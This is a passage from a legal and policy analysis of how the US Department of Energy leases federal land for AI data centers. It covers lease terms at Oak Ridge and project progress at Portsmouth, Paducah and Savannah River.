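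The government's main defense in such cases is the sovereign acts doctrine, under which it is not liable as a contractor for "public and general" acts it performs as a sovereign. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man who had bought silk from the government lost money when a federal railroad embargo delayed the shipment. He could not recover his losses because the embargo wasn't aimed at his contract. The defense failed in *Winstar*, partly because a main purpose of the 1989 law was to release the government from promises like the ones in that case.

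In *Mobil Oil v. United States* (2000), two oil companies had paid $156 million for leases off North Carolina before Congress passed a law that delayed approval of their exploration plans. The leases required the companies to follow certain existing laws and future rules issued under those laws, but not a new statute of this kind, so the government had to return the money.

Whether data center tenants on federal land could get compensation for a new rule depends largely on whom the rule covers. If Congress required every large AI developer in the country to submit its models for testing, tenants would have to comply and would probably get no compensation. If it imposed testing only on companies with existing federal leases, they could claim damages as the oil companies did. They probably could not get the testing law struck down for breaching their leases, because the remedy for a breach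 of contract is normally a payment.

The department can shift some of this risk when it drafts the lease. At Oak Ridge it proposed that tenants follow federal, state and local laws "as they may be amended from time to time." It also reserved the right to require further security measures if it found a new risk during the lease. A tenant that signed a clause like that would have agreed in advance to tougher security rules. The tenant could still argue that the department was using the clause for something unrelated to security, and a vaguer clause would make that argument easier.

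### Environmental review comes first

A company that wins a solicitation doesn't yet have a secure right to build, because the department must complete its review under the National Environmental Policy Act. At Oak Ridge, the department gave itself the option of signing a lease after the review or signing a conditional lease before the review was finished. The conditional lease would end if the department decided against the project after the review.

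In the meantime, the company could apply for permits and produce engineering studies, but it generally could not build or disturb the ground. The department may let the company draft the review documents, or have it pay for a contractor who works under the department's direction. The department can avoid a full new study if it has already excluded that category of project from detailed review. One of the two Oak Ridge tracts also had a 2011 environmental assessment that covered a range of industrial uses, so the department planned to check whether the assessment also covered a data center.

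The conditional lease has to leave the government able to refuse the project. In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), an appeals court held that the government could issue oil and gas leases in two Montana national forests without a full environmental study if the leases barred companies from occupying the surface. It needed the study before issuing leases under which it could no longer refuse all drilling. A data center lease that let construction begin before the review was done would be defective for the same reason. Courts have deferred more to agencies on the content of these reviews since the Supreme Court's *Seven County* decision in 2025, but the agency still has to complete a review or find a valid exemption.

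Historic preservation and cleanup laws also limit how the land can be used. About 83 acres of the land on offer at Oak Ridge belong to a national historical park on the site of K-25, a wartime uranium plant that was once the largest industrial building in the world. The department presumed that a data center there would have to show visitors how big the old plant had been. On the same tract, tenants could not use the groundwater and needed the department's approval to dig.

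The government also has a good time to negotiate before the lease becomes binding, because it can still withdraw at little expense, while the company has spent money on designs and wants certainty for its lenders. Perkins Coie warned clients that the leases would be complex to negotiate and that federal reviews could threaten the department's aggressive timetable.

### Does local zoning apply?

A city can't zone the federal government, because federal law is supreme over state and local law. It is less clear whether a city can zone a private company on federal land. In *Goodyear Atomic v. Miller*, a 1988 case about the Portsmouth plant, the Supreme Court treated a federally owned plant doing federal work as protected from direct state regulation, even if a private contractor ran it, unless Congress clearly allowed the regulation. A data center that SB Energy owns and leases to OpenAI has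 a weaker claim to that protection, because the building is private and the work is commercial.

The Court had already allowed some state regulation of private business on federal land. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), it ruled that California could require a company mining in a national forest to get a permit meant to limit environmental damage. The Court assumed, without deciding, that federal law would stop the state from dictating how the land was used. It is therefore unclear whether zoning applies to private businesses on federal land, but many state environmental rules probably do.

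The department can settle many questions about state and local law by contract, and it did so differently for two tracts in the city of Oak Ridge. For the tract beside the national laboratory, it said that local zoning did not apply but that it would coordinate with local governments. For the K-25 tract, which is surrounded by private land, it expected the tenant's use to be consistent with the city's industrial zoning. Tenants on both tracts would have to follow state and local laws, including building codes, and pay any property taxes. If the department grants an easement under section 1314, it can also transfer legal jurisdiction over the land to the state. On the private part of a mixed campus like Portsmouth's, ordinary local law applies.

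### A clause requiring tests of every model

Suppose a Department of Energy lease required the government to test every model trained on the site before its release. At Paducah, the department could rely on the Hall Amendment and argue that the tests promote national security. A court would probably accept that, especially if the tests checked whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Under section 161(g) alone, the department would have to connect the tests to its own functions. It could cite the expertise of its nuclear weapons laboratories in judging whether a model's answers reveal dangerous information.

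The clause would be easier to defend if it covered only models trained on the site. Biden's version also covered models merely stored or run there. That may be lawful, but it looks more like a rule for the AI industry than a condition on using the land. Even "trained on the site" needs a definition, because a company might do most of a model's training in Ohio and the last few weeks in Texas.

The clause should also say what happens after a test. The tenant has little to object to if the developer only has to provide access and wait 30 days. A government power to forbid release would strengthen the speech and regulation arguments, and the department would want Congress to authorize that power explicitly.

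Whether the government has to pay for the clause could depend on when the department proposes it. If the solicitation included the clause, bidders could adjust their bids or decide not to bid. If the department tried to add it ten years into a lease with no testing terms, the tenant could refuse, and ending the lease over that refusal would probably be a breach. The department might try to require testing under the lease's security provisions, but those at Oak Ridge covered cyber, physical and supply-chain risks to the project, and a dangerous model isn't obviously any of these.

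At a site like Portsmouth, even a valid lease clause would reach OpenAI only through a "flow-down", a requirement that SB Energy put the same terms in its contract with OpenAI. Ideally, the government could also enforce those terms against OpenAI directly. The department would have to get the flow-down requirement into the lease before SB Energy and OpenAI settled their contract, because SB Energy could not later impose testing on OpenAI without OpenAI's consent.

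## What does a lease let the government do?

The Department of Energy's Oak Ridge solicitation, issued in September 2025 and revised that October, is the fullest public account of what the department wants from a data center tenant. Its terms would have given the department a strong say in who owned and occupied the data center, some say in how the tenant secured it, and almost none in which models anyone trained there. The department turned down the proposals in 2026, so no tenant signed on these terms. They were its opening position, and a company with a good project might have negotiated some of them away.

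### Four solicitations and no public lease

In the autumn of 2025, the department invited proposals for each of the four sites it had selected in July.

| Site | Office in charge | Issued | Proposals due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | Nuclear Energy | September 8, 2025 | November 7, 2025 |
| Oak Ridge | Science, with Environmental Management | September 30, 2025 | December 1, 2025 |
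| Savannah River | National Nuclear Security Administration | September 30, 2025 | December 5, 2025 |
| Paducah | Environmental Management | November 4, 2025 | January 30, 2026 |

Sources differ by a few days on some of these dates. The table follows the Department of Energy's announcements for Idaho (*Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025)), Savannah River (*NNSA Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*) and Paducah (*U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025)). The Paducah deadline comes from Perkins Coie, which dates that solicitation to October 31.

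On January 26, 2026, four days before the Paducah deadline, the department announced that it had temporarily paused all its solicitations for AI and energy projects on its land while it reviewed them (the Department of Energy's *Request for Proposals* (2026)). It chose companies for Savannah River and Paducah in July. None of the four solicitations covered Portsmouth, the site of the largest project, so that project may have quite different terms.

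No signed lease for a data center on the department's land appears to be public, and one may not exist. Latitude Media's *How Trump's attacks on offshore wind could put data centers at risk*, written in the summer of 2026, describes SB Energy as already leasing the Portsmouth site. But in August a spokesman said the department was still working to complete and sign leases at Portsmouth and Paducah, Pounds reported. Both accounts could be right if SB Energy has a preliminary or partial agreement.

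The Department of Energy attached a draft ground lease to its *Request for Proposals* for the tract beside the national laboratory at Oak Ridge. A procurement database's page for the request briefly summarizes the draft and the department's answers to bidders' questions. The summary gives the subjects of the lease's main clauses but not their wording. The request itself is much more specific.

### What the tenant may do there

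The tenant could use the site only in ways the lease permitted, and those uses had to be compatible with the site's mission. Compatibility is easy to show at Oak Ridge, where the laboratory's mission covers energy, national security and scientific research, including AI.

In practice, compatibility seems to mean not interfering with the laboratory's work. The Department of Energy listed clauses it might require, depending on the deal. In one, the tenant promises not to materially interfere with the department's operations and to make reasonable changes to its own activities, on request, to accommodate new government facilities or programs. If the laboratory built a sensitive instrument nearby, for example, the department could ask the tenant to reduce vibration from its cooling plant. The department would find it much harder to use the clause to change the tenant's plans for training AI models,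 unless the training disrupted the laboratory.

The department also prohibited any activity on the property that endangered the project's workers, the community or government staff. This rule is part of a short list about security and operations at the site, alongside a ban on uses that conflict with environmental and land use constraints. A court would therefore probably take it to mean fires, leaks and other physical hazards, even if an official tried to apply it to a dangerous AI model.

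The Department of Energy also wanted to find ways for a project on the tract beside the laboratory to support the laboratory's own computing needs from as early as October 2028, and it mentioned the laboratory's "sovereign AI capabilities." In *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, the department promoted the offer to companies as "more than a ground lease." These were goals for choosing and negotiating with a tenant, and the department did not require the tenant to meet them.

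### Consent to new tenants

The transfer clause gives the department the most control over who uses the cluster. The tenant could not transfer or assign the lease, or sublease any of the property, without the department's prior written approval, which the department could withhold "for any justifiable reason."

That standard gives the landlord wide discretion. Weak security at the proposed subtenant would surely count as a justifiable reason. A refusal to let the government test its models might count too, if the department could connect the tests to national security or the purposes of the lease. The department could also approve a subtenant on conditions, such as accepting security rules directly. It would have to set those conditions when it approves the sublease, because the clause does not let it reopen the sublease afterward.

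The department sounded less strict in its answers to bidders. According to the procurement database, it told them there were no restrictions on future tenants except foreign entities, and that mergers and acquisitions were allowed with its consent. Bidders could reasonably have concluded that the department would approve any American AI company, but the written clause still gave it the right to refuse one.

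An AI developer that rents a whole building or hall has a sublease, which the department must approve. OpenAI's 20-year arrangement with SB Energy would be a sublease wherever it covered federal land. A developer that buys computing over the internet as a cloud customer normally gets no interest in the property, so the consent clause probably wouldn't apply to it, even if it used every chip in the building.

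The department asked bidders to describe who would use the data center, for how long, and what would happen if a planned customer left. It would have learned about the first customers from the answers, but it asked to help it judge whether the project would make money. It did not reserve a right to approve later customers.

### What lenders need

Companies build data centers largely with borrowed money. On leased land, the lender takes the tenant's rights under the lease as security, since it can't take the land itself. If the tenant stops paying its debts, the lender can take over the lease and find another operator.

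At Oak Ridge, the tenant needed written approval before pledging its interest in the lease, its cash flow or any share in the project's ownership. It also needed approval for two common financing arrangements: cross-collateralization, in which a company's assets in one project secure its debts on another, and cross-default, in which missing a payment on one contract also counts as a default on another. The department promised not to withhold approval unreasonably for these two arrangements, which left it less freedom than it had over subleases.

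These clauses should keep the tenant's financial trouble elsewhere from spreading to the federal site without the department's knowledge. They also let the department learn early who might take control of the site, because a lender that takes over a failed project either becomes the new tenant or chooses one.

The draft lease also has conditions for mortgaging the tenant's interest, according to the procurement database. Lenders on ground leases usually want the landlord to warn them of a default and give them extra time to fix it before ending the lease. Agreeing to that would make it harder for the department to act quickly. A bank can pay overdue rent in a day, but it could need months to replace an operator with bad security. A careful drafter would make an exception for urgent security problems, and lenders would probably charge more for the loan as a result.

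### Foreign owners, partners and equipment

The department's most detailed terms covered foreign influence. A bidder had to be organized under US law, have a physical place of business in the country, and have majority domestic ownership and control. SB Energy would probably have failed the last requirement if it had bid at Oak Ridge, because it is a subsidiary of Japan's SoftBank.

The department banned any "entity of concern" from taking part in the project. The term comes from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and it covers organizations and people on several government lists:

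- two Defense Department lists of companies with ties to the Chinese military;
- the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the organizations on it;
- a list under a law on human rights abuses against the Uyghurs in China;
- anyone the Energy Secretary identifies as an unmanageable threat to national security, or an unmanageable risk of stealing American intellectual property.

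The last category is the most flexible because the Secretary, in coordination with the department's intelligence office, can add a company that no other agency has listed.

The bidder and each proposed participant also had to disclose their foreign connections. Throughout the lease, the tenant would have had to update the disclosure within 15 business days of learning of a change, such as a foreign investor buying a stake.

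One of the possible mandatory clauses goes further and requires notice before certain events, most of which involve a "foreign country of concern." In the CHIPS and Science Act, that term means China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and any other country the State Department adds, and the clause presumably covers the same countries. The events include new parent companies, investments, debts and joint ventures, as well as any change to the board of directors, whatever the new director's nationality.

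Two of the events that the tenant must report come close to regulating AI. The tenant must give notice if it or a project partner plans to license or transfer technology in the project's technology area to a country of concern. An AI developer that counted as a partner might therefore have to report a plan to license a model to a Chinese company, even if it had trained the model elsewhere. The tenant must also report equipment changes that would give anyone from a country of concern physical or remote access to the equipment. The department was probably thinking of Chinese suppliers who maintain their machines from abroad. But a Chinese company that rents chips over the internet also has remote access to them, at least in a loose sense, so the clause might cover some cloud customers that don't need approval as subtenants.

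After a notice, the department can review the risk and demand changes. It can require a person or company to leave the project, and if it can't reduce a significant risk enough, it can end the lease. The tenant cannot appeal the department's decision on the review. The tenant might still be able to sue for breach of contract if the department acted in bad faith, but it would be risky for a company to rely on that.

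### Entry and security duties

The department and its agents could enter the property at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency, for any purpose that did not conflict with the tenant's permitted use. They did not have to pay for the visit or reduce the rent. The tenant also had to put up a fence if the department wanted one, and the fence could not stop officials from entering without notice in an emergency.

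An inspector could use this right to enter to check doors, cameras and cooling equipment. The inspector could probably also count chips, since counting need not interfere with running a data center. But the right would not let the inspector log in to the tenant's computers, and the department proposed no general right to copy the tenant's operating records or see what its customers were running. It left reporting requirements for the final lease.

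The department could get some of that information through the security plan. Each bidder had to submit a plan for dealing with cyber, physical, supply-chain and other risks, and the department would refine the winning bidder's plan with them. The final plan would be based on existing standards and depend on both the project and the site's security needs. During the lease, the department would keep reviewing and monitoring security, and could demand more precautions when this revealed new risks.

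The security plan is the best place in the document for rules on protecting model weights. Model theft is a cyber risk, so the department could ask for limits on who may copy the weights or for special monitoring of network links that leave the building. But it did not name a standard in advance. The repealed conditions from the Biden order would have required standards for model weights by name. A tenant could offer the ordinary security certificates of a commercial data center and argue that these were "existing standards."

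Security doesn't seem to have been the department's top priority when it planned how to choose a winner. It scored proposals on five factors, and the most important were the return to the government and the bidder's financial capability. The security plan was one of 17 topics under the "project plan," which was one of the two least important factors. The department could still have excluded a bidder over an unacceptable risk, but bidders had little reason to compete by offering much better security.

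The site developer also may not control the AI developer's software. SB Energy, for example, could lock the doors and screen the guards, but an AI developer would normally manage its own accounts, encryption keys and copies of the weights. The site developer could promise the government good practice in those areas only if the AI developer had made it the same promise.

### How the government could end the lease

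The department reserved the right to terminate the lease under conditions it would define in the lease. The solicitation lists two such conditions: a serious security risk or a risk of foreign influence that the tenant can't sufficiently reduce. It does not specify what else counts as a default or how long a tenant has to fix one.

According to the procurement database, the draft lease adds a national emergency and a change in the laboratory's mission as grounds for termination, neither of which is the tenant's fault. How easily the department could use these grounds depends on how it defined them. Presidents often declare national emergencies, and dozens are usually in force at once, most of them to impose sanctions. If any declared emergency were enough, the department could end the lease almost whenever it liked, and few banks would lend against it. If the department had to show that it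 needed this particular land for the emergency, it could rarely use the clause.

A change in mission is a more realistic worry for tenants, because the department has a good deal of influence over what its laboratories do. A future Secretary who wanted the land for a government supercomputer could have a defensible reason to take it back. The database's summary does not mention compensation or a notice period, which a tenant's lawyers would look for first.

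The department's leasing statutes have no formula for what the government owes a tenant when it cancels a lease, so the tenant would have to rely on the compensation it negotiated or sue for breach of contract. Latitude Media compares data center leases with offshore wind leases, for which Congress has set such a formula.

The wind leases also suggest that a government can remove a tenant without a termination clause by paying it to leave. In 2026 the Interior Department paid four groups of developers about $2.7 billion to give up nine lease areas. One of them, the French oil company TotalEnergies, took $928 million for two leases. According to Latitude Media, the government had no right to cancel those leases because it had never suspended the company's work for the required five years. Seven states have challenged the payments in court. Tony Irish, a former Interior Department solicitor,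 warned that a later administration could do the same to a data center.

Terminating the lease would stop the cluster from running at that site, but it is slower and clumsier than an owner's ability to turn off the machines. The department would not control the electricity either, so it could not cut off power during a dispute. At Oak Ridge, the tenant had to arrange its own power, water and communications with outside providers, and it could not connect to the department's electrical equipment without permission. These terms protect the laboratory from the data center's demands.

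### Who gets the buildings

When the lease ended, early or on time, the tenant would have to demolish or remove whatever structures the department chose, clear away its waste, and return the land to its condition at signing. In natural areas, the department might compare the restored land with a similar plot nearby for more than five years. The tenant would also have to post a bond that would pay for the demolition if the tenant went bankrupt.

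Alternatively, the department could keep any or all of the improvements without paying for them. This return of property to the landlord, called "reversion," is common in long ground leases. A data center tenant might have spent billions on the halls, cooling systems and electrical equipment, and if the lease ended early because of a default, the department could claim them for nothing, subject to other laws.

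Owning the improvements on a site would probably not give the government a working cluster, because an improvement is usually something fixed to the land. Racks of chips can be removed, so they normally remain the property of whoever bought them, which might be the site developer, the AI developer or a finance company. The department did not claim the computing equipment or any model stored on it. The government could therefore end up with a building and its cooling system but have to buy its own chips, which are the most expensive part.

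The tenant of the tract beside the laboratory would also have lost operating time, because it had to finish removing its facilities 24 months before the lease ended, unless the parties changed the schedule. If a 20-year lease also had to cover development and construction, the data center would operate for about 14 to 16 years. For the K-25 tract, the department let the tenant remove its facilities during the 24 months after the lease ended.

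### No promise to buy, and no claim on the computing

The department said repeatedly that nothing in the solicitation or the lease would oblige it to buy anything from the project. It described the deal as a real estate transaction not covered by the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchases. The project had to be viable without government money, apart from possible federal loans.

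This protects taxpayers if the tenant fails, but it also leaves the government without the controls a customer has. In an ordinary purchase, the government can specify what it wants, inspect the product, and usually end the contract for its own convenience if it pays the supplier's costs. As a landlord that buys nothing, it gets none of these rights unless it writes them into the lease.

The department did not require companies to offer computing power, but it reserved the right to favor a proposal that gave the site access to it.

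None of the solicitation's terms, including its possible mandatory clauses, mentions model weights, requires anyone to test a model, or reserves computing capacity for the government. Training comes up only as a type of work the data center might do, for example where the department asks how efficiently the tenant could turn electricity into "AI inference and/or training workloads." The terms do not require the tenant to report a training run or get permission before starting one. The database's summary of the draft lease does not cover these subjects either.

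The department reserved the right to add any requirement needed to make the lease comply with the law or department policy, and it could break off negotiations whenever it thought they weren't going well. If the department had had a written policy on protecting frontier models, its negotiators could have cited it.

### How Idaho, Savannah River and Paducah differed

The department offered up to about 100,000 acres at Idaho, compared with 245 at Oak Ridge. For Idaho, *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a first operating period of ten years or more and says the department would consider renewals after a formal review. At Oak Ridge, the department told bidders to expect leases of 20 to 30 years, with options to renew.

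If the department kept the first lease term at Idaho close to ten years, it could use the renewal to update the security requirements in the late 2030s, a decade or two earlier than at Oak Ridge. Developers want a longer term because it delays that renewal, and their customers may insist on one.

In Idaho, the department would not supply fiber connections, power from its own network or the use of its federal water rights, so tenants would have to buy water rights on the open market. Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* says the department has historically encouraged tenants there to sign separate service contracts with the contractor that runs the laboratory. A tenant that depended on those services would have another reason to stay on good terms with the people who run the site. McDonald and colleagues' summary describes computing for the department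 as something applicants could discuss, so it was optional there too.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, described the Savannah River lease in almost the same words as the Oak Ridge one. Under the department's notice, the tenant would finance, build, own, operate and eventually dismantle the project. The main difference is that the agency later chose to negotiate a phased lease for a 1 GW data center, according to the department's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026). A phased lease can give the government a second chance to bargain, but only if the company needs fresh approval for each new part of the site. The agency can then hold back the next part until the company has fixed any problems with the first.

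The Department of Energy seems to have been more open to foreign money at Paducah than at Oak Ridge, where it would not consider offers from foreign companies. According to a summary of its *Commercial AI & Energy Generation Infrastructure Program Request for Offer*, the department told Paducah bidders that its Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security would review leases involving foreign ownership, and that a tenant would need written consent before transferring its rights to a foreign-influenced entity. A review makes sense only if some foreign-owned bidders could pass it. The Paducah rule gives officials more discretion and lets in large investors from friendly countries, but it also depends more on how carefully those officials do the review.

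### An example: a foreign-backed fund buys the AI developer

Suppose a company leases the tract beside the Oak Ridge laboratory on the terms above, builds a data center there, and rents the halls to an American AI developer for 15 years. Four years later, an investment fund with foreign backers agrees to buy the AI developer.

The department has its best chance to exercise control before the rental starts. Because the rental is a sublease, the site developer needs the department's written approval, and the department can look into the AI developer's owners, staff and security before deciding. It can also require the sublease to include a clause on any later sale of the AI developer. If it approves the sublease without that clause, it will be in a weaker position afterward.

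The consent clause probably doesn't apply when the fund buys into the AI developer. The AI developer is still the subtenant, though its shareholders have changed, and the site developer has not transferred the lease or sublet to anyone new. Many commercial leases avoid this problem by treating a change of control as a transfer, but the Oak Ridge terms extend the consent requirement only to changes in the ownership of the project itself, which the AI developer doesn't own.

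The disclosure rules are more useful if the AI developer counts as a "participant," "partner" or "team member." The department used all three terms without making clear whether they included customers. A customer that helped write the proposal and was due to use the whole building would probably qualify, but one that signed up three years later could argue that it had only rented space.

If the AI developer is covered and the fund has Chinese backers, the site developer must notify the department before the sale. If the backers are from the United Arab Emirates, for example, the site developer probably does not have to give advance notice of the sale itself, but it would if the sale changed the AI developer's board. Either way, the site developer must update its disclosures within 15 business days of learning about the new owners. It may learn late, because the AI developer has little reason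 to discuss a confidential sale with its landlord unless their contract requires it.

The department then reviews the risk. If the fund is on one of the lists of entities of concern, its purchase could trigger the ban. The fund might reply that it only owns shares in the AI developer and does not participate in the project. The department could avoid that argument, because the Secretary can identify the AI developer itself as an entity of concern, or officials can find an unacceptable foreign influence and require the developer to leave. If the fund is less worrying, they might only bar its staff from the building and the computers.

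All these orders go to the site developer, because the AI developer has no contract with the department. Among the possible mandatory clauses, only the one against kickbacks expressly requires the site developer to copy its terms into other contracts, and only into contracts for supplies and services it buys, such as concrete work. Nothing expressly requires it to pass the foreign-influence rules on to the AI developer. If the sublease has no matching clause, the site developer may have to break its agreement with either the government or the AI developer, the customer that pays most of its income.

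If the department does remove the AI developer, the fund loses the use of the Oak Ridge cluster but still owns the company and keeps its staff and every copy of its model weights. The lease gives the department no power to block the sale or to make the company delete anything. For that, the government would need the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses and can recommend that the president block them. The committee's powers over the sale do not depend on who owns the land under the computers. The department asked Oak Ridge bidders how they would deal with the committee if it had jurisdiction over their projects. It also reserved the right to share what it learned about foreign risks with other agencies, and in this example an early warning to them could be the most valuable thing it does as landlord.

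The department could require the AI developer to accept the security and foreign-ownership terms directly, in exchange for a promise to honor its sublease even if the main lease ends. The developer is likely to want this promise, called a non-disturbance agreement, because a sublease normally ends when the main lease does, so a company renting a gigawatt of computing could lose it if its landlord defaulted. Large subtenants in commercial property often ask the landowner for such an agreement, and here the developer would have to ask the department.

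## Who is building at the Department of Energy sites?

As of early December 2026, no company appears to have laid the foundations of a data center at any Department of Energy site. The department has found developers for three sites: SB Energy at Portsmouth, Brookfield at Paducah and Amentum at Savannah River. Only Portsmouth has a publicly named AI developer, OpenAI. Most of the Portsmouth campus will be on private land beside the federal site.

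### How the list of four changed

The department cut its 16 candidate sites to four in July 2025, but the outcomes have not matched that list. Of the four, Paducah and Savannah River have developers. The department turned down the proposals for Oak Ridge and does not appear to have announced a winner for Idaho. Portsmouth was among the original 16 but not the four.

The Trump administration announced the Portsmouth project in mid-February 2026 as part of a trade deal with Japan, according to *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026). SB Energy had started surveying land around the old Portsmouth plant in late 2025, while other companies were preparing bids for the four official sites.

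The two largest projects are at closed uranium plants, while the two sites without a developer have working laboratories. The Department of Energy now describes Paducah as part of an "American Energy Hubs" initiative to find new uses for its former sites. A tenant at a closed plant would not disturb scientists working nearby. The department may also have a stronger legal position at closed plants, because the Hall Amendment covers closing sites.

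Officials' announcements can make a project sound further along than it is, and may describe a plan that binds nobody. When the Department of Energy selects a company, the company gets the chance to negotiate a lease. The department warned that choosing Amentum "does not constitute a final lease award." A signed lease gives the company a right to the land, but the company still needs permits, power and money before it can build.

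| Site | Site developer | Planned size | AI developer | Stage in early December 2026 | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | SB Energy | 10 GW, with 8 GW for computing | OpenAI | Some land cleared; no public sign that the federal lease is final | In phases, 2028 to 2032 |
| Paducah | Brookfield | 1.8 GW, with about 1.2 GW for computing | None named | Developer selected; no public sign of a signed lease | 2031 or 2032 |
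| Savannah River | Amentum | 1 GW | None named | Selected to negotiate a phased lease | No date given |
| Oak Ridge | None | None | None | Proposals turned down for now | None |
| Idaho | None announced | None announced | None named | No public result | None |

### Portsmouth: two federal buildings out of 17

On March 20, 2026, the energy and commerce secretaries broke ground at the old uranium plant with executives from SB Energy, its parent SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio. The first phase would cover 189 acres, about a twentieth of the federal site, according to the Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026). The partners planned 10 GW of data centers and 10 GW of new power generation, including 9.2 GW from natural gas. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) puts the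 cost of the gas plants at $33.3 billion, with money from Japan, and the cost of new transmission lines at $4.2 billion. It gives no cost for the data centers.

In May, SB Energy applied to the state for a permit to build a 10 GW complex on 1,016 acres of private land, mostly farmland north and east of the plant. A spokesperson told Forster that 10 GW was the total for the federal and private land and that the company had not decided how to divide it. In *Portsmouth Data Center*, its notice to the federal council that coordinates permits, the company described a larger area of about 2,700 private acres and did not ask the Energy Department for permitting help.

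By the autumn, SB Energy, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, had told investors that it expected a substantial majority of the buildings to be off federal land, according to Salley's *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (2026). The current plan has 17 data center buildings, only two of them on the department's property. One is a smaller building inside the road that rings the old plant, and the other is just outside that road on its east side, according to WKKJ's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026).

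The company lists a combined computing capacity of 8,024 MW for the 17 buildings, an average of 472 MW each. If the two buildings on federal land were average-sized, they would have about 940 MW, or 12 percent of the total. The real federal share is probably lower because one of the two is small.

Even if the department obtained every condition in Biden's order, its lease would therefore cover only two of the campus's 17 buildings. OpenAI leases each building separately from SB Energy, so SB Energy could copy the department's security rules into two of those leases and leave the other 15 unchanged. OpenAI could then do its most sensitive work in those 15 buildings.

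OpenAI might also link the buildings into one cluster and spread a training run across federal and private land, which would make it harder to apply a rule for models trained on the site.

The timing may also have weakened the department's bargaining position. OpenAI signed its 17 leases in August, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*. Later that month, the department still had not signed its own lease with SB Energy, so OpenAI could probably refuse any new conditions.

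In March, the Department of Energy (2026) had sounded more definite, saying that it "is leasing" land to an affiliate of SB Energy and that SB Energy had promised to pay for faster cleanup as part of the agreement.

### What has happened on the ground at Portsmouth

The groundbreaking in March was ceremonial. *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that satellite images from late October and early November show cleared land near the first two building footprints but no foundations. SB Energy lists all 8 GW as contracted but not under construction, according to a summary of its filing by the financial data service Quartr.

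It is still unclear whether the first working buildings will be on federal land. Two average buildings would have slightly more capacity than the 0.8 GW that OpenAI expects in 2028, which would fit the department's original plan to start on its own site. But according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*, the federal permitting dashboard describes two data center buildings on about 1,300 acres of private land, so the first phase could just as well be there.

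Building on that private land still requires a federal permit because the work would affect streams and wetlands. The Army Corps of Engineers leads the review and is due to complete key parts of it in late December 2026, according to the published schedule. The Corps can set conditions to protect the water, but that gives it no obvious way to regulate the AI models. In July the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency found a related state application incomplete and asked for more information on wetlands, endangered species and alternatives. By October the state had approved a permit for stormwater during construction, Salley found, but the records did not show final approval for every proposed building.

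Most of the campus's power supply hasn't been built yet. Beyond the first 0.8 GW, the campus needs new gas plants, a pipeline and a transmission line about 50 miles long. The gas plant furthest along would generate 1.77 GW, and the state siting board has scheduled hearings on it for December 10 and January 6. The plant's developer hopes to start construction in early 2027 and begin operating in phases from the third quarter of 2028. In November, SB Energy told investors that the campus's gas plants were "not yet financed or constructed," Cape Fear Advisors reported.

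OpenAI will start paying only when capacity is completed and ready. Its leases also let it terminate them, or use other remedies, if SB Energy misses certain milestones. The campus could therefore be much smaller than 17 buildings, and the federal share could rise or fall depending on which buildings SB Energy completes.

### OpenAI and Nvidia's stakes in Portsmouth

SB Energy has completed or is building 13 power projects, but it has never operated a data center. It is also closely tied to its main customer, OpenAI. OpenAI and SoftBank together invested $1 billion in SB Energy in January (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also holds warrants, which are rights to buy shares on set terms, valued at $5.5 billion. SB Energy has promised to buy at least $50 million of OpenAI's software and services through 2028, TechRepublic reported.

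The department would depend on SB Energy to enforce lease conditions against OpenAI, but SB Energy has reason to avoid disputes with OpenAI. OpenAI is an investor in SB Energy and has leased at least 8 of the 8.8 GW of data center capacity that SB Energy has under contract.

Nvidia, which will supply the computing equipment, has also guaranteed up to $105 billion for the first 4.25 GW, or roughly nine of the 17 buildings. If OpenAI became insolvent or failed to pay its rent, Nvidia would generally cover the difference between the lease's guaranteed value and what the owners recovered through a new lease or a sale. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for any such payments. Nvidia could also take over a lease itself or help find another tenant, according to Data Center Frontier.

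The next company to control the computers could therefore be one that Nvidia chose. On federal land, terms like those at Oak Ridge would let the department approve or refuse a new subtenant. The department would not have this landlord's power over the private buildings.

SB Energy still has to raise a lot of money. The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reports that the company might postpone going public until next year. If it does go public, the department will have more public information about its tenant, because listed companies must disclose major contracts and risks. SB Energy's filings already contain more detail about the campus than the department's announcements do.

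### Paducah: a developer without a named AI customer

The department announced its choice for Paducah on July 29, 2026. Brookfield will develop and operate the data center campus on part of the old plant site, and NextEra Energy will build and own the power supply. Two local cooperatives, Big Rivers (wholesale) and Jackson Purchase (retail), will deliver the electricity. The city's utility, Paducah Power System, is a "community partner."

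NextEra plans 2 GW of gas generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. The Kentucky campus would draw up to 1.8 GW, including about 1.2 GW of computing capacity, according to *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (Tamborrino, 2026). Tamborrino gives 2032 as the completion date for the full project, while the department expects construction to finish in 2031.

The partners put the investment at more than $100 billion, all of it private. That seems too much for buildings and a power plant alone. At Portsmouth's planned price of about $3.6 billion per gigawatt, 2 GW of gas generation would cost a little over $7 billion. Even with batteries and power lines, most of the money must be for the data center, and the total probably includes the chips.

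The department has not named an AI developer for the Brookfield project. It calls the project an "artificial intelligence and high-performance computing innovation campus," which could mean training models, running them for customers or doing scientific simulations. Brookfield is an investment firm, so it will probably rent the space to one or more technology companies.

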